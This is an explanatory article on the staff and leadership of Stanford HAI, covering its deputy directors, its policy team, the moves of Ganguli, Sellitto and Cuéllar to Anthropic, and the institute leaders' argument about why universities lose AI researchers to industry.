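Li and her fellow directors all had other work, so staff ran the institute day to day. Two people are known to have held the top staff post, Michael Sellitto until June 2022 and Russell Wald since November 2023. Both had worked in government relations or foreign policy rather than AI research. Sellitto and the institute's first research director both left for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

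### Sellitto, Wald and the gap between them

Sellitto was the institute's first staff member and its founding deputy director, according to *Michael Sellitto*, his biography at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. From 2015 to 2018 he worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House National Security Council. Before that he advised two deputy secretaries of state, William Burns and Antony Blinken. At Stanford he also co-wrote the AI Index. According to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), the institute more than doubled in size under him during the pandemic, and he left in June 2022.

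The institute seems to have had no deputy director for the next seventeen months, and several people most likely shared the work. The annual report names no successor and lists Wald as managing director for policy and society. According to his Singapore FinTech Festival biography, Wald left that job in 2022, a year before his promotion, so he may have taken over some of Sellitto's work early. Landay had also become vice director by the time the report came out.

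Stanford HAI made Wald deputy director on November 7, 2023. He then signed the opening letter of its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) with the co-directors, including Landay. No staff member had joined the co-directors in signing the previous year's letter. The 2023 report's letter mentions the institute's fifth anniversary, in March 2024, as upcoming, so Landay was probably already a co-director some months before the summer of 2024.

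By November 22, 2024, Stanford HAI was calling Wald executive director. It seems to have given him the new title for work he was already doing, since his later biography adds only finance and communications to what he oversaw as deputy director.

### The policy team

Wald learned this work at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research center at Stanford. According to Stanford Law School, he managed its national security programs and assisted the fellows Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, and Amy Zegart, now an associate director of Stanford HAI. He ran Hoover's government relations from 2016 until 2020, when he joined Stanford HAI as its first director of policy.

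Wald had also run a cybersecurity boot camp for congressional staff at Hoover, which gave him a model for one on AI. The first AI boot camp, in August 2022, brought 26 staffers from both parties to Stanford. They studied what AI meant for international security, jobs and health care, and visited laboratories. The speakers included the law professor Daniel Ho, the English professor Michele Elam and Li. By then the institute had six training programs for officials, aimed at more than 100 people in total.

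The policy team also turned professors' research into short briefs, explained new laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and answered federal agencies' requests for advice. In 2023 it started a summer fellowship that placed people in the White House, a Senate committee and think tanks. That September it began a series of AI courses for federal employees.

Wald's part in the national AI research resource is harder to isolate. The institute first proposed the idea in March 2019, according to Stanford HAI's own timeline, and Wald arrived later. He co-wrote the 2021 blueprint, spoke at public events on how to design the resource and was still pressing Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act in November 2024. Since Ho had done much of the research, Wald probably contributed mainly by keeping the campaign going for years and knowing whom to approach in Washington.

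Elena Cryst now runs the policy team as director of policy and society. She held the title in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Elena Cryst* page still listed it on November 23, 2026. She most likely took over after Wald's promotion. She has written about language models for languages with little digital text, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and, with Landay, what governments mean by "AI sovereignty."

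Vanessa Parli, who used to direct the institute's research programs, is now managing director for programs and external engagement. Her duties include policy engagement and the AI Index, according to Sektor 3.0's speaker biography, *Vanessa Parli*. Cryst may therefore report to Parli rather than directly to Wald.

### Who went to Anthropic

Three people with ties to the institute have taken prominent jobs at Anthropic. Two were on the institute's staff, while the third, Cuéllar, was an affiliated professor who joined the company from another employer.

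| Person | Role at Stanford HAI | Role at Anthropic | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ganguli | Staff: founding research director | Founder and head of the societal impacts team | About 2021 |
| Michael Sellitto | Staff: deputy director | Head of geopolitics and security, later head of global affairs | June 2022 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Professor: senior fellow | Chief global affairs officer | August 2026 |

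Ganguli, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, is the only one of the three whose reasons for moving are known in any detail. In an article for *The Verge*, *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Field (2025) traced his decision to May 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3. Ganguli saw no sign that progress was slowing, tried to picture the effects on society five years later and decided he had to get involved. He was then recruited by his friend Jack Clark, a former OpenAI policy director who had co-founded Anthropic.

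He also preferred the way the company organized research. Like Landay, Ganguli believes in "team science," and he told Field that he had sometimes struggled to get people at Stanford to work that way because universities are set up differently. Anthropic also gave him access to data he could not have studied from outside. His team built Clio, a tool that sorts conversations with Claude into topics so that researchers can see how people use Claude while protecting users' privacy.

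The drawback is that Anthropic has to approve what the team publishes. Ganguli said that executives had always supported him, and the team has published unflattering findings, including a network of spam bots that the company's safety filters had missed. Publishing such findings is evidence of independence. But Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit, so employees were unlikely to complain. The team had nine members in December 2025, in a company of more than 2,000. Anthropic has since made it part of the Anthropic Institute, a larger research group under Clark.

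Sellitto's new job was more like his old one, since he had dealt with governments at Stanford too. He sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July 2026. In January 2026 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of four people who are supposed to hold the company to its public mission. He gave up that seat to work for Anthropic, which announced his new job on August 4.

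Cuéllar reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and manages the company's relations with governments, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). Anthropic needed the help because the Pentagon had blacklisted its technology that year and the Trump administration had temporarily barred it from selling its two most advanced models to foreigners. Cuéllar had served in three presidential administrations and had co-led, with Li, the report behind California's AI safety law, which Anthropic endorsed.

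Anthropic described Cuéllar in its announcement as a current professor at Stanford Law School and a senior fellow of the institute. Stanford HAI's list of people did not include him in late November. He may have given up the fellowship, or the list may be incomplete. Sellitto's biography still listed him as head of global affairs that month, so Sellitto presumably now works under Cuéllar.

### Moves into government and from industry

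Some of the institute's professors have gone into government, and it has been easier for them to return. Susan Athey stepped down as an associate director in July 2022, a month after Sellitto left, to become chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division. She later returned to the institute as a senior fellow.

Others have advised governments without leaving Stanford. Ho was a senior advisor on AI to the Department of Labor while he was an associate director. Rob Reich advised the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In September 2026 Governor Newsom chose him for a group of four experts on AI oversight (Pinney, 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*). The group will advise on how outsiders should check AI companies' safety claims and on an emergency shut-off for the most advanced models.

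The institute has also recruited from industry. In January 2025 it announced that Yejin Choi of Nvidia would become a professor and senior fellow. Choi works on giving language models common sense and on making smaller models more capable. Her move is a weaker example of a return from industry than the headline's "NVIDIA's Yejin Choi" suggests, because she had been a professor at the University of Washington and the announcement described her as still a senior director at Nvidia. She may have held both jobs for a time.

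Peter Norvig, who had long worked at Google and co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had joined HAI as an education fellow by 2022 and taught a course on human-centered AI. Carlos Guestrin, the director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), had worked at Apple.

### Why the leaders think universities lose people

Wald told students in a talk on January 15, 2025, that about 70 percent of people who earn doctorates in AI go into industry and 20 percent into academia, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI executive director calls for reform in academia to stay competitive* (2025). He said tenured professors were leaving too, which worried him because they train the next generation. He wanted the government to put more money into public research.

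The talk was based on *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief that he, Cryst, Li and four colleagues had published the month before. They wrote that companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power as universities and built models 50 times larger, and concluded that no university in the world could build a system to match the best commercial ones. A researcher who wants to work on such systems therefore has to join a company.

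In October 2025, Etchemendy, Landay, Li and Manning extended the argument in Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good*. They cited reports that Meta had offered top researchers $100 million or more to join, and called this a sign of a "market failure of universities." They argued that companies pay so much because few people know how to build large models, and that this skill is rare because universities lack the computing power, data and software engineers to teach it. They proposed team science, in research centers that would share staff, computers and data across several universities and countries.

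Ganguli's case supports the essay's argument. He left Stanford about four years before the essay appeared, and he gave much the same diagnosis of how universities organize research. He has also used that diagnosis to recruit. Two of his researchers, Saffron Huang and Kunal Handa, were considering graduate school at MIT when he pointed out that his team was already doing the work they hoped to do in their doctorates, with engineers and designers to help. Their main worry was whether a company would let them publish research that made it look bad.

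The argument fits the other two cases poorly, because Sellitto and Cuéllar went to Anthropic to work with governments, which does not require a supercomputer. Pay could have influenced all three, since AI companies often offer researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and sometimes millions in stock. However, Field found that many people in the industry already earn so much that they choose jobs based on mission.

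The remedy also may not keep people at universities. Better-equipped centers would train more students to build large models, and companies would want to hire them. That would still be a success by the essay's own standard, because one of its criticisms is that universities fail to prepare students for such jobs. More computing power would help keep professors only if the lack of it is the main reason they leave.

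All of the leaders were also asking for money for institutions like their own, and Li was running a company that competed for the same researchers. She joined AMD a year later. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who do not run university institutes, though they don't make the figures on computing power wrong.

### Why these cases do not give a departure rate

Two senior staff members left for the same company, but this does not show how often the institute's staff go to AI companies. The annual report for 2021–22 listed nine staff members, including Sellitto. Only three of them were among the 38 people on Stanford HAI's *Staff* page in 2025: Wald, Parli and Panos Madamopoulos-Moraris, who runs industry programs. The institute reported the next job of only one of the other six, Sellitto. The remaining five, who worked in administration, fundraising, communications,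 education and strategy, could have joined AI companies, moved to other parts of Stanford or retired.

Well-known cases are also a biased sample. Companies announce senior policy appointments and journalists profile people like Ganguli, but few people notice when a program manager changes jobs or stays. The three moves to Anthropic therefore do not show that it hires more of the institute's people than OpenAI or Google does. The policy team has kept several of its people. Cryst, Daniel Zhang and Caroline Meinhardt worked on both the 2024 brief about universities and the 2026 brief about world models. Sha Sajadieh, who managed industry partnerships in 2025, was leading the AI Index by April 2026.

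The result would also depend on who was counted. Including Cuéllar would mean including every affiliated professor, and the institute's network has more than 400 scholars, about ten times the size of its staff. Most of them have never worked for the institute, so a professor who takes a company job may be leaving a department or, like Cuéllar, another employer.
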